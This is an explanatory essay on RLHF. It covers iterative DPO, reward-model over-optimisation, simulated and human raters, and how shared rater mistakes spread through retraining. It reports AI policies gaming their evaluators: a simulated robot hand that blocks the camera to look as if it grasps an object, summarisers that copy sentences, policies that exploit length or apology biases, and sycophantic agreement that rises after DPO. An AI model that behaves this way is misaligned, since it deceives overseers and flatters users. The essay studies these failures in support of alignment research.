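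AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare answers and adjusts the win rate for their length. The starting model's win rate was 10.2%, which rose to 22.5% with ordinary DPO and 31.3% with iterative DPO. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the starting model scored 53.4, ordinary DPO 61.8 and iterative DPO 60.4. The extra rounds raised the win rate but did not make answers more truthful than a single pass of DPO had.

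The reward model that labelled the pairs never changed. Iterative DPO kept the policy's implied scores in line with that reward model's scores for the new answers, but it did not make the reward model more accurate on them, as fresh human comparisons could have done. Dong and colleagues found that the policy's answers grew much longer than the starting model's, possibly because the reward model was slightly biased toward length, and they tried subtracting a length penalty from its scores.

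### Who supplies the labels now

The accounts from 2022 and 2023 do not show what Anthropic or Meta does today, and public detail is scarce. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who describe Amazon's open training recipe in *Rufus-Air*, complain that most reports on post-training read like system cards and leave out what another team would need to repeat the work. Recipes for open models include these details, but they are weak evidence about the largest closed models, whose developers can afford far more human labelling.

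Several recent open recipes get their preference labels from other models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of language models, combines two kinds of pairs for DPO and finds that their benefits complement each other. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 of these pairs take the preferred answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better. In another 125,000, a GPT model chose the preferred answer. A further 10,000 pairs cover multi-turn conversations.

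These labels have their own biases. *Olmo 3* reports that the preference data favoured longer answers until the developers controlled for length. The 2026 paper reports that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or siding with the user, more than doubled after DPO.

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a recipe that reuses a public dataset from the Olmo 3 project. Both answers in each pair come from Qwen models, so none of the comparisons in this stage involve the trained policy's own answers. The stage is a single pass over fixed data and has no equivalent of steps 2 and 3 of the loop.

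People can still contribute to the labels indirectly. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), a research paper on reward models, uses public datasets, one of which combines automatic filtering with human verification. A large Qwen model then judges each pair against explicit criteria, and the researchers discard the pair if the model's judgment contradicts the existing label. This filter removes many careless labels, but a mistake survives if the model and the original labeller both make it. The filter can also remove a correct label if the model misjudges the pair.

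In Amazon's recipe, Chang and colleagues keep the reward model fixed. They train a public base model in eight stages, starting with fine-tuning on examples, moving through mathematics, coding, following instructions and using tools, and ending with RLHF. The reward model is Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which anyone can download, and the team commissioned no new human labels. They took 75,815 prompts from the dataset Anthropic collected for its 2022 work and ignored the human choices that came with them. The policy generates new answers throughout the RLHF stage, so the reward model always scores current outputs, but it is never trained on them.

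To reduce the risk of over-optimisation, the team limits how long the policy trains against this reward. Earlier stages use rewards that are harder to exploit, and the team uses the reward model only at the end. They also penalise overlong answers and avoid prompts whose answers the reward model scores unreliably. When they tried a more varied set of prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse. They judged prompts with complex constraints unsuitable because the reward model could not reliably detect whether an answer met them.

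With these precautions, the last stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult open-ended prompts, from 83.1% to 89.1%. On the benchmark's creative-writing prompts, it rose from 38.6% to 53.0%. The other benchmarks the team monitored, which covered mathematics and instruction-following, changed by at most 1.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the Arena-Hard answers, so the gains reflect agreement between a fixed reward model and another model's preferences.

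## What repeated retraining improves in simulation

Anthropic and Meta each ran the retraining loop while their raters, prompts and training settings were changing, so their records show only roughly what retraining itself contributes. Researchers can replace the raters with a gold reward model, then run the same loop many times and change one step at a time. Wolf and colleagues did this in the first systematic study of over-optimisation across several rounds.

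### Four rounds with a simulated rater

The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of 52,000 instructions for testing methods that learn from human feedback. The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels, and the reward models under test had 70 or 160 million parameters. Each method ran for four rounds, and each round used 1,000 new comparisons and 6,000 steps of PPO. Most methods were repeated with eight random seeds, and one with four.

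The experiments used a very low KL penalty (β = 0.0001), so a KL divergence of 200 reduced the policy's reward by only 0.02 points. The low penalty makes over-optimisation easy to observe, but the late stages of each run are probably more extreme than a developer would allow.

In the first round, the gold score rose and then collapsed, falling below zero once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed above zero even past 200, however the researchers merged the comparisons. When they kept all comparisons and restarted the policy from the starting model, the proxy and gold scores moved closer together in every round, and the policy reached higher gold scores for the same divergence.

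Most methods gained little after the third round. One reason may be that the second batch doubles the number of comparisons, while the fourth increases it by only a third. There is also less error left to correct by then.

Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, which influence the policy most. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full spread of proxy and gold scores on 2,000 unseen prompts. They first rescaled both sets of scores to have mean 0 and variance 1, since shifting or stretching a reward model's scores doesn't change which policies it favours. They then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

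average k(proxy, proxy) + average k(gold, gold) − 2 × average k(proxy, gold),

where k measures how close two scores are, with 1 for identical scores and values near 0 for distant ones. The result is zero when the two sets of scores have the same distribution. It can miss some errors, because two reward models could produce the same distribution while giving the high scores to different answers.

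The discrepancy fell as the policy moved towards the kind of answers in the latest comparisons, then rose again as it moved past them. This happened in every round, most sharply in the first. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds under every method because each new policy still trained until it wrote answers unlike those in the latest comparisons. Retraining lets the policy go further before the reward model becomes unreliable.

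More rounds of retraining might not fix the rest of the problem. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem showing that repeated retraining settles on a stable reward model, but it applies only if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. PPO doesn't generally meet this condition.

### Why some versions of the loop worked better

Keeping all the comparisons worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. This means the fourth-round reward model learns from 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. If the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues found also holds here, the first-round reward model was a weak baseline, and some of the improvement comes from having enough data.

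The runs that used only the newest comparisons help separate the effect of newer answers from the effect of more data. Their reward models learned from 1,000 comparisons in every round, yet the fourth-round policies did much better than the first-round ones. More data can't explain that gain, so the newer answers must have helped. This result agrees with the controlled test by Bai and colleagues, although it comes from the setting with only four seeds.

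Drawing a fixed-size sample from all rounds did about as well as using the newest comparisons. Including each prompt exactly once in the sample helped only slightly. Keeping all the comparisons therefore seems worth the extra work, but that work grows with each round. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* proposes updating the reward model from each new batch without storing the old ones, which keeps the work per round constant.

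Combining the reward models from different rounds worked less well than combining their data. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores or their parameters did about as well as using the latest model alone. Earlier studies found larger benefits, but they combined reward models trained on similar data. Here the older reward models were trained on answers that the current policy no longer produces, so including those models may bring back errors that the latest one has corrected. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one did nearly as well by the fourth round as combining all the data.

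The choice of which model to train from in each round had the most lasting effect, and returning to the starting model was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that returned to the starting model improved in every round, even though old comparisons were sampled in the same way.

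A better reward model can't easily fix an over-optimised policy, because PPO learns only from answers the policy generates. Long optimisation concentrates the policy's probability on a few kinds of answer. The new reward model may score another kind much higher, but if the policy generates that kind only once in a million samples, it will almost never appear in training.

Blending the last policy's parameters with those it had at the start of the round gave steady improvement on average, but did not recover the runs that had over-optimised badly. It worked much better with the larger reward models, and Wolf and colleagues think it might eventually match a full restart.

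### Updating after every 64 comparisons

In those experiments, each policy trained for thousands of steps between batches of labels. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, shortened the interval to 64 comparisons. The Google DeepMind team trained Gemma models with 9 billion parameters on 200,000 prompts covering subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science.

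The simulated rater is a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It chooses between answers at random according to the Bradley–Terry probability, so it sometimes picks the answer it scored lower.

The researchers compared four procedures. Offline RLHF collects every comparison from the starting model and trains one reward model. Periodic RLHF is the loop described in the previous section, which trains new reward models and policies from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons. Online RLHF updates the existing reward model after each batch of 64 and then immediately updates the policy. Information-directed exploration is online RLHF with a method for choosing which answers to show the rater.

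To update the policy on a pair of answers A and B, the online procedures multiply the usual gradient for making A more probable by

P(A preferred to B) − 1/2 + ε.

A separate term keeps the policy close to a running average of its own recent parameters. The researchers call the small positive number ε an "affirmative nudge". Without it, if A has a 73% chance of beating B, A gets a signal of +0.23, and B gets −0.23 when the pair is reversed. With ε = 0.05, an invented value, the signals are +0.28 and −0.18.

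Online training without the nudge improved for a while and then collapsed, plausibly because lowering the probability of B frees probability for other answers, including bad ones that nobody has compared. With the nudge, the two signals add up to slightly more than zero, so training favours the kinds of answers the policy already writes. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate also limited the damage, but neither worked as well as the nudge.

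Information-directed exploration adds 100 small predictors to the reward model, which increases its size by less than 5%. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, giving 120 possible pairs, and the simulated rater sees the pair on which the predictors disagree most. When the prompt asked whether a remark was positive or negative, the predictors disagreed most about whether "positive" or "Neutral" was the better answer. They disagreed least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between those two would teach the reward model almost nothing.

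This selects for uncertainty about what the rater will choose. If raters reliably preferred a certain kind of polished wrong answer, the predictors' outputs would converge on that preference, and the method would be less likely to request more ratings of such answers.

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. This tenfold reduction in labels comes from both frequent updates and better-chosen pairs. It doesn't account for the extra computation needed to sample 16 answers to each prompt.

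The researchers also project a thousandfold saving, with a million comparisons doing the work of a billion. This figure comes from fitting both sets of results with the formula

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of comparisons, a is the number at which the win rate would be 50%, and b controls how fast it rises. A billion comparisons is 5,000 times the largest number in the experiments. The formula also assumes that both methods keep approaching a 100% win rate without levelling off earlier. The tenfold saving is therefore a measured result in simulation, while the thousandfold one is a guess about how the curves continue.

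### Adapting to new answers without new labels

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so other researchers have tried to get more out of the old ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give more weight to old comparisons between answers that the current policy would be likely to write. This is called importance weighting. For a pair in which W won and L lost, the weight is

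w = [π(W | x) × π(L | x)] / [π_0(W | x) × π_0(L | x)],

where π is the current policy and π_0 is the starting model that wrote the answers. The reward model then trains on w times the usual loss. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting model to write W and half as likely to write L, the pair gets a weight of 1.5.

The weighted average over old pairs equals, in expectation, the ordinary loss over new pairs from the current policy. The probability that a rater prefers W to L would appear in both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so it cancels. This cancellation assumes that raters judge a given pair the same way whichever policy wrote it, and it means that weighting can't correct a wrong label.

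Weighting can help even with unlimited old data, because a reward model usually can't match the raters everywhere and fits best where it has the most examples. Ackermann and colleagues show this with a tiny reward model and a policy that chooses points on a plane. Ordinary training stalled, but three stages of weighted retraining brought the policy close to the best possible result.

The weights are much harder to use with language models. Suppose each answer in a pair has 50 tokens, the pieces of words that a model writes one at a time, and the current policy makes every token 10% more likely. The pair has 100 tokens in total, so its weight is 1.1^100, or about 13,800. A handful of such pairs would dominate the training. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, and if that weight doubles, offsetting the increase from sampling error takes about four times as many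 comparisons.

To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 13,800 into about 1.01. They also kept each ratio below 10 before applying the power, so no final weight can exceed about 1.002. A pair that the current policy is a billion times less likely to write keeps about 98% of its weight. The correction in the language experiments was therefore far weaker than the one in the theory.

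The method was tested on Reddit summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labeling about 278,000 pairs and judging the results. Across three seeds, summaries from a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with ordinary PPO beat the dataset's reference summaries 62.9% of the time. Retraining the reward model twice during the run raised this to 73.6%. It added about 19% to total training time and required no new labels. The gain was smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter chatbot, from 66.1% to 69.5%.

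Much of the improvement seems to come from another change, which was to measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting model after each retraining. In a single-seed comparison, ordinary PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with only the new reference model scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 71.7%. The new reference model alone accounted for nearly two thirds of the 12-point gain. The comparison did not include retraining with equal weights, so it's unclear how much of the remaining 4 points came from the weighting.

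Each stage continued training the policy from the previous stage, an approach that had failed for Wolf and colleagues. It may have worked here because the policies had probably over-optimised much less before each new stage. Ackermann and colleagues usually used a KL penalty of 0.05 or 0.1 and trained their reward models on hundreds of times as many comparisons. Continuing from the last policy may be safe when that policy is not badly over-optimised, which would also fit the good results that Dong and colleagues had with this approach. As with the repeated rounds of new labels, the benefit eventually shrank. Further single-seed runs reached 74.4% after four stages and 74.9% after five.

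Importance weighting can only reuse answers already in the data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly, which the policy exploited until training collapsed. If none of the old comparisons contains a reply full of apologies, reweighting them won't show how raters would judge one. The paper instead gives the reward model information from the policy's internal states, which differ between normal and over-optimised answers. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the current policy's unlabelled answers during training, and reports faster learning and better scores on the true reward.

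A method called MetaRM also uses unlabelled answers. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, noticed that after PPO, a reward model often gives nearly the same score to different answers to the same prompt. They measure how well it separates k answers, s_1 to s_k, by

J = (2/k²) × the sum of σ(|r(x, s_i) − r(x, s_j)|) over all pairs of answers.

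With five answers, J is 0.4 if all the scores are equal and approaches 0.8 as they spread apart. Each training step has two parts:

θ′ = θ + η × ∇J(θ)

θ_new = θ − α × ∇L(θ′)

Here θ stands for the reward model's parameters, ∇ for a gradient, L for the usual loss on the old labelled comparisons, and η and α for step sizes. The first line temporarily changes the parameters to spread out the scores of the new answers. The second line uses these temporary parameters to calculate a correction that fits the old labels better, then applies it to the original parameters. According to the paper's analysis, an old comparison has more influence if learning from it also helps separate the new answers.

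J depends only on the size of the differences between scores, so swapping the scores of a good and a bad answer leaves it unchanged. Only the old labels indicate which answer should score higher. Dou and colleagues found that MetaRM was about as accurate as ordinary training on held-out comparisons from the original data, but that doesn't show whether it ranks the new answers correctly.

The MetaRM experiments used 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and real human labels from Anthropic's dialogue data and the Reddit summaries. People compared answers to 100 prompts per task without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the share of comparisons that each round's policy won against the starting model, with ties counted separately.

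| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 48% | 63% | 72% | 68% | – |
| Helpful dialogue | 44% | 65% | 69% | 65% | – |
| Summaries | 54% | 57% | 63% | 77% | 69% |

The early gains are large, but with 100 prompts each percentage has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so no single decline after the peak is conclusive. The same pattern appears in all three tasks, which makes a real limit to the gains more likely, and GPT-4 also judged the answers less favourably after the same rounds. In a direct comparison on helpful dialogue, people preferred the best MetaRM policy in 67% of cases and a policy trained with ordinary PPO in 5%. The comparison is somewhat biased towards MetaRM because the researchers had picked its best round.

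### When the rater is right by definition

Wolf, Asghari, Ackermann and their colleagues each used one simulated rater both to supply the labels and to judge the final policy, so the rater could not be wrong, as in Gao and colleagues' simulations. When Ackermann and colleagues replaced their gold reward model with GPT-4.1 nano as a check, they again used one model both to label and to judge.

A rater trained on human feedback doesn't solve this. If the people who supplied feedback for the Gemini-based rater shared a mistake, the rater may have learned it, and the experiment would count answers containing that mistake as better.

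Dou and colleagues' study is a partial exception, because people supplied the labels and judged the results. But the researchers asked the judges which answer was better, more useful and harmless, and did not check their verdicts against known correct answers. GPT-4's verdicts mostly matched the judges', but this is weak evidence that the judges were right if fluent mistakes can mislead both.

One of Asghari and colleagues' examples is a math problem with a checkable answer. The task is to find how far someone walked at 10 km/h, given that they would have gone 20 km further in the same time at 14 km/h. The policy trained by offline RLHF set up the right equations in neat, numbered steps, but then subtracted 1 from 7/5, got 3/5 instead of 2/5, and answered 33.33 km. The policy trained with information-directed exploration correctly answered 50 km. If the simulated rater had preferred the neat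 solution with the wrong subtraction, retraining would have made such solutions more common, and the reported win rate would still have risen. These experiments therefore can't show whether retraining corrects human mistakes or spreads them.

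## What raters miss in polished answers

Human raters, unlike simulated ones, can be wrong, but only on questions whose answer doesn't depend on their choice. A rater who prefers an answer with the wrong dose of a medicine has probably made a mistake, whereas preferring a cheerful tone to a neutral one is a matter of taste.

### When a preference counts as an error

Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three reasons developers might follow a rater's choice. Under the extension model, raters judge on the developers' behalf, and a choice is wrong if the developers would have chosen differently. Under the evidence model, raters report on something that neither they nor the developers decide, such as whether a dosage is correct or a community finds a word offensive. Under the authority model, a representative group of raters settles a question much as a legislature does,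 and within reasonable limits its decision can't be mistaken.

Coyne treats raters' judgements of factual accuracy as evidence. But he classes the summarisation projects of Ziegler, Stiennon and their colleagues as extension, because the researchers' own judgement defined a good summary. By that standard, a mistake that the researchers also miss doesn't count as one. Many projects never tell raters which standard to apply. In a 2022 project, OpenAI instructed raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne notes that a rater could take this to mean applying company policy, community standards or their own opinion.

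A rater who chooses the less accurate answer isn't always making an error. Stiennon and colleagues describe a Reddit post by a bride anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary claimed that she doubted whether to try on dresses, which she hadn't quite said. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four of seven raters chose the inaccurate summary. They may have missed the inaccuracy, or they may have noticed it and cared more about the gist of the post. The label is the same either way, but only the first is an error, because those raters would have wanted to know about the inaccuracy before choosing.

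### A robot hand and a copying machine

An early case comes from robotics. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that accompanied the paper by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The policy instead learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, and raters approved because the hand appeared to be holding it.

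The video gave these raters too little information about depth, so more care would not have helped them much. More comparisons from the same angle would probably have reinforced the mistake. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easier to judge. The post calls this behaviour tricking the evaluators, but it requires no intention to deceive. Training favours whatever raters approve of, and these raters approved when the hand was in the right place on the screen.

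Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisation models that exploited a gap in the raters' instructions. The researchers collected labels throughout training and refitted the reward model 19 times, using up to 60,000 labels in all. They told raters to penalise information missing from the source, but said nothing about copying. The starting model sometimes copied sentences, and those summaries were usually accurate, so training reinforced copying. By the end, the policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles.

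The raters preferred the policy whose summaries were more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found that 26 of the copying policy's summaries were accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 6 for each from the starting model. But the raters' preference did not match the researchers' own judgement, since the researchers had wanted summaries and got excerpts. Raters even preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained policy's summary, by 55% to 45% for Reddit and 60% to 40% for news.

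Raters preferred the policy trained with the retrained reward model about two thirds of the time over one whose reward model had learned only from the starting model's summaries. The copying went uncorrected partly because of how the labelling company, Scale AI, checked its workers. It mixed in test questions on which trusted raters had agreed, but these used summaries by the starting model. As the policy changed, the real comparisons looked less and less like the test questions, so the quality checks suffered from distribution shift, as a reward model does. Labels also arrived so quickly that some from poor raters had gone into training before anyone identified those raters.

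Stiennon and colleagues later described the 2019 summaries as high-quality according to the raters but "fairly low-quality according to the researchers". They switched to large batches, which left time for checks. Raters also had to write down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have overlooked. Summaries that simply copied text from Reddit posts did poorly with these raters.

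### Confidence, agreement and length

A polished error is a wrong answer whose fluency, confidence or structure makes the mistake hard to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of confidence. They gave five language models hidden instructions to respond cautiously or with authority, and in simple or complex language. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

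In an experiment covering 1,500 outputs, one group of crowdworkers scored the answers from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the language was. Since a change of tone might also change how many mistakes a model makes, the researchers carefully annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones. The clearest sign of bias is that crowdworkers marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers' count apparently fell because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language had a weaker effect. The researchers found fewer factual errors in complex answers, but crowdworkers' estimates barely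 changed.

Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, though good answers may simply sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same rated quality. The models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

A separate experiment with 900 outputs measured how much each type of error lowers an overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the request lowered it much less. These weights come from errors that crowdworkers did mark, so giving an error too little weight is a separate failure from missing it. A reward model trained on overall preferences would learn both failures, penalizing the factual errors people notice only slightly and the rest not at all.

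*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that in existing comparison data, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. Both people and reward models preferred convincingly written answers that agreed with the user over correct ones "a non-negligible fraction of the time".

A correlation between agreeing with the user and being preferred by raters can overstate the raters' error, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three preference datasets with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied in size between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that parts of the data contain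 pressure to agree, depending on the topic, the user's openness and how raters were instructed, but that preference data doesn't uniformly teach flattery.

Length poses the same difficulty, since a longer summary can cover more of the source. In Stiennon and colleagues' tests on news articles, raters gave each article's first three sentences an average of 6.23 out of 7 and the much shorter human-written summaries 5.54. Adjusting for length lowers the first score to an estimated 5.68, so length accounts for about four fifths of the gap. On Reddit posts, the same adjustment reduced the largest policy's win rate by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%.

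Recent studies of human raters and polished text mostly measure preference rather than missed errors. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people tended to prefer scientific texts revised by a language model, especially for clarity and excitement. The effects were moderate, individual raters varied widely, and greater clarity is a real improvement. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) is more relevant to missed errors. Over three rounds of evaluation, its participants took dense information and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. These features hid some factual errors from them.

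Formatting may influence people less than it influences the language models that now supply many preference labels. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers in plain prose with answers in markdown, which adds formatting such as headings and bullet points. Two volunteers judged 30 pairs each and chose markdown 57% of the time, but 60 verdicts are too few to rule out no preference. Four of the five language models tested as judges chose markdown 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the volunteers did.

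### What makes errors harder to catch

Checking a fact takes much longer than judging how well a sentence reads, so raters who are short of time tend to rely on what they can check quickly. This may have happened with the copied sentences in 2019. Wen and colleagues later compared time-limited raters' judgments with known correct answers, but the interpretation of their experiment is disputed.

Raters without access to a source may be unable to find an error however long they look. They can check two summaries by rereading the article, but to compare two claims about electoral law they have to look for information elsewhere. The robot hand was an extreme case because the hand itself hid the information raters needed.

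The raters' skill matters too, because, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2017, the method is only as good as the evaluator's sense of which behaviours look correct. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. The study found errors in 52% of the answers, yet people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human-written ones 39% of the time, apparently because of their wordy, chatty style. People still preferred the human answer in most comparisons, and the two figures don't show how many of the preferred ChatGPT answers were wrong.

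Comparing two answers can also hide a mistake that both contain. Even an expert who spots it can't record it by choosing between them, because a penalty that lowers both scores equally leaves their difference unchanged. The choice then depends on whatever else differs, perhaps tone or layout. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking raters to describe a summary's problems or propose a correction instead. Two raters may disagree about which problem is worst and still accept that each has found a real one. Later work on written critiques builds on a similar idea.

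### Disagreement and shared mistakes

Developers often report how frequently raters agree, but agreement is a check on accuracy only if raters make their mistakes independently. A simple model shows the difference. Suppose raters compare a plain correct answer with a polished wrong one. Each rater notices the mistake with probability q and then chooses the correct answer. A rater who doesn't notice it chooses the polished answer with probability s. The chance that a rater chooses wrongly is then

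(1 − q) × s.

Suppose that raters who notice the mistake choose the correct answer, and that 70% of those who miss it choose the wrong one (s = 0.7). If 40% of raters notice the mistake, 42% choose the wrong answer. A majority vote is then wrong 38% of the time with three raters and about 5% of the time with 101. If only 20% notice it, 56% choose the wrong answer, and the majority is wrong 59% of the time with three raters and about 89% of the time with 101. Extra labels correct random error in the first case, but they make the wrong result more certain in the second, where the error is systematic because raters tend to err in the same direction. When s is 0.7, adding raters helps only if more than about 29% of raters notice the mistake.

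Raters' errors seem to be partly independent and partly shared. Stiennon and colleagues found that, on comparisons labeled by several raters, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three raters agreed 77% of the time. The majority would have agreed 81% of the time if raters had disagreed with the researchers independently of one another and equally often on every pair. The lower figure means that raters tended to disagree with the researchers on the same pairs. Some of these pairs may have involved a shared mistake, and others were probably close calls, since the researchers often disagreed with one another too.

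Agreement also depends on which answers raters see. In the same project, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that the difference in quality between two answers strongly affects agreement, so developers who select for high agreement may get easy comparisons that teach little. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports 72.6% agreement between raters in OpenAI's 2022 project, but the screening process had favoured people who agreed with the researchers, so the raters could have shared the researchers' mistakes.

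The 2019 data suggest that raters may have shared a standard that the researchers did not. In an appendix, Ziegler and colleagues report that raters choosing among four summaries agreed with each other 46% of the time but with the researchers only 38%, while the researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time. Chance agreement would be 25%. The evidence is weak because the 38% figure has a margin of error of 5 points, and the paper's main text gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and raters.

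Raters can also lack a common preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite answers, varying features that reward models often favour, and had three people judge each pair of answers. Its agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so it can't fall below 67%. If the agreement rate is a, the share of unanimous votes is 3a − 2.

| Feature varied | Reported agreement | Unanimous votes (calculated) |
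|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 85.7% | 57% |
| Structure | 80.7% | 42% |
| Jargon | 77.3% | 32% |
| Sycophancy | 74.1% | 22% |
| Length | 71.9% | 16% |

Three people choosing between two answers by coin flip would be unanimous a quarter of the time and have an agreement rate of 75%, or somewhat less if they could also declare a tie. The agreement rates for length and sycophancy look respectable but are therefore close to chance. Raters agreed much more about vagueness and structure, but the rates alone don't show which version they preferred or whether they were right.

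Random and careless labels are usually easier to detect than mistakes that raters share. *Judging the Judges* excluded the answers of a third volunteer, who chose "Response 1" with the same confidence for all 30 pairs. A careful rater who always trusts a confident tone leaves no such pattern, and the mistake is even harder to detect if the other raters make it too.

### Where raters catch mistakes

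Raters do well when the evidence is in front of them and the task is short. When Stiennon and colleagues tested edited summaries, people preferred the improved version about 86% of the time without knowing which one it was. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers gave the lower rating to an answer taken from a different prompt over 97% of the time, but that test mainly measures attention. The crowdworkers also let a poor overall impression affect their judgement of the facts. They marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although putting an answer under the wrong prompt doesn't make its claims false.

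A surprising preference can also be correct. Stiennon and colleagues suspected an error when their trained raters preferred the first three sentences of news articles to human-written reference summaries. In 20 of the 143 comparisons they examined, raters favoured the copied sentences by at least 3 points. In 13 of those 20, the reference summary left out one of the article's key points, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The reference summaries were highlights from news sites, often written for people who had already read the headline. The researchers concluded that the raters' judgements were reasonable. The preference for copied news summaries in 2019 may therefore have been partly justified too.

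Discussion also helps. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had talked over. This suggests that many of the first disagreements came from details someone had overlooked, though agreement after discussion doesn't prove accuracy, since one person may persuade the others of something false.

The researchers' annotations in the assertiveness experiment are the closest these studies come to measuring the performance of careful experts. The researchers found factual errors that crowdworkers had missed, which suggests that many of the errors were detectable with enough effort. But the same annotations served as the estimate of the true error rate, so the results omit any errors the researchers missed. Such annotation is also expensive, and 300 examples for each type of error is far fewer than the comparisons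 Meta collected for Llama 2.

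## How a rater's mistake passes into successive reward models

When most raters share a mistake, the reward model learns it as a pattern, and the policy then writes more answers that lead raters into the same mistake.

### One wrong number on its way round the loop

The worst test case from Bai and colleagues was a detailed explanation of American presidential elections that gave the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. Suppose a policy sometimes writes this explanation, sometimes a plainer answer with the correct total, and sometimes an answer that breaks off mid-sentence.

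Raters prefer every other answer to the broken one. Few of them look up the number of electors, so they choose the detailed explanation over the plain correct answer more often than not, and the reward model learns to score it higher. The labels don't include the number 270, so the reward model probably learns something broader, such as that raters prefer exact figures and tidy paragraphs, which also raises the scores of answers with other invented figures. Optimisation then makes all these answers more common. In the next round, raters see the detailed explanation more often and choose it again, adding new labels that agree with the old ones.

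Meanwhile the broken answer gets a low score, and the policy almost stops producing it. Losing broken answers and gaining polished errors both raise the policy's average score and win rate, so a developer can't tell from either number how much of each has happened.

A choice between two answers that both give 270 carries no information about that error, and such pairs become more common as the error spreads. When a tenth of the policy's answers contain the wrong number, 1% of random pairs contain two wrong answers. When nine tenths do, the figure is 81%. In both cases, 18% of pairs set a wrong answer against a right one. A careful rater who joins the project when most answers are wrong has few chances to choose the right number over the wrong one.

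### Random flips and consistent mistakes

Suppose instead that raters know the answer but each label flips with probability e, perhaps because someone clicks the wrong button. If a share P of raters prefer answer A, the share of labels that favour A is

P × (1 − e) + (1 − P) × e = (1 − 2e) × P + e.

With e = 0.2, a preference of 0.90 becomes 0.74. The difference in scores shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, so the policy still moves towards A, but more slowly. The order of the scores stays the same at any flip rate below one half.

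A developer who knows the flip rate e can undo the effect of the flips by subtracting e from the observed share and dividing by 1 − 2e. At e = 0.2, this turns 0.74 back into 0.90. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects the DPO loss for a known flip rate. It proves a bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the optimal one, and flips increase that bound by a factor of the order of 1/(1 − 2e), which is about 1.7 at e = 0.2 and 5 at e = 0.4.

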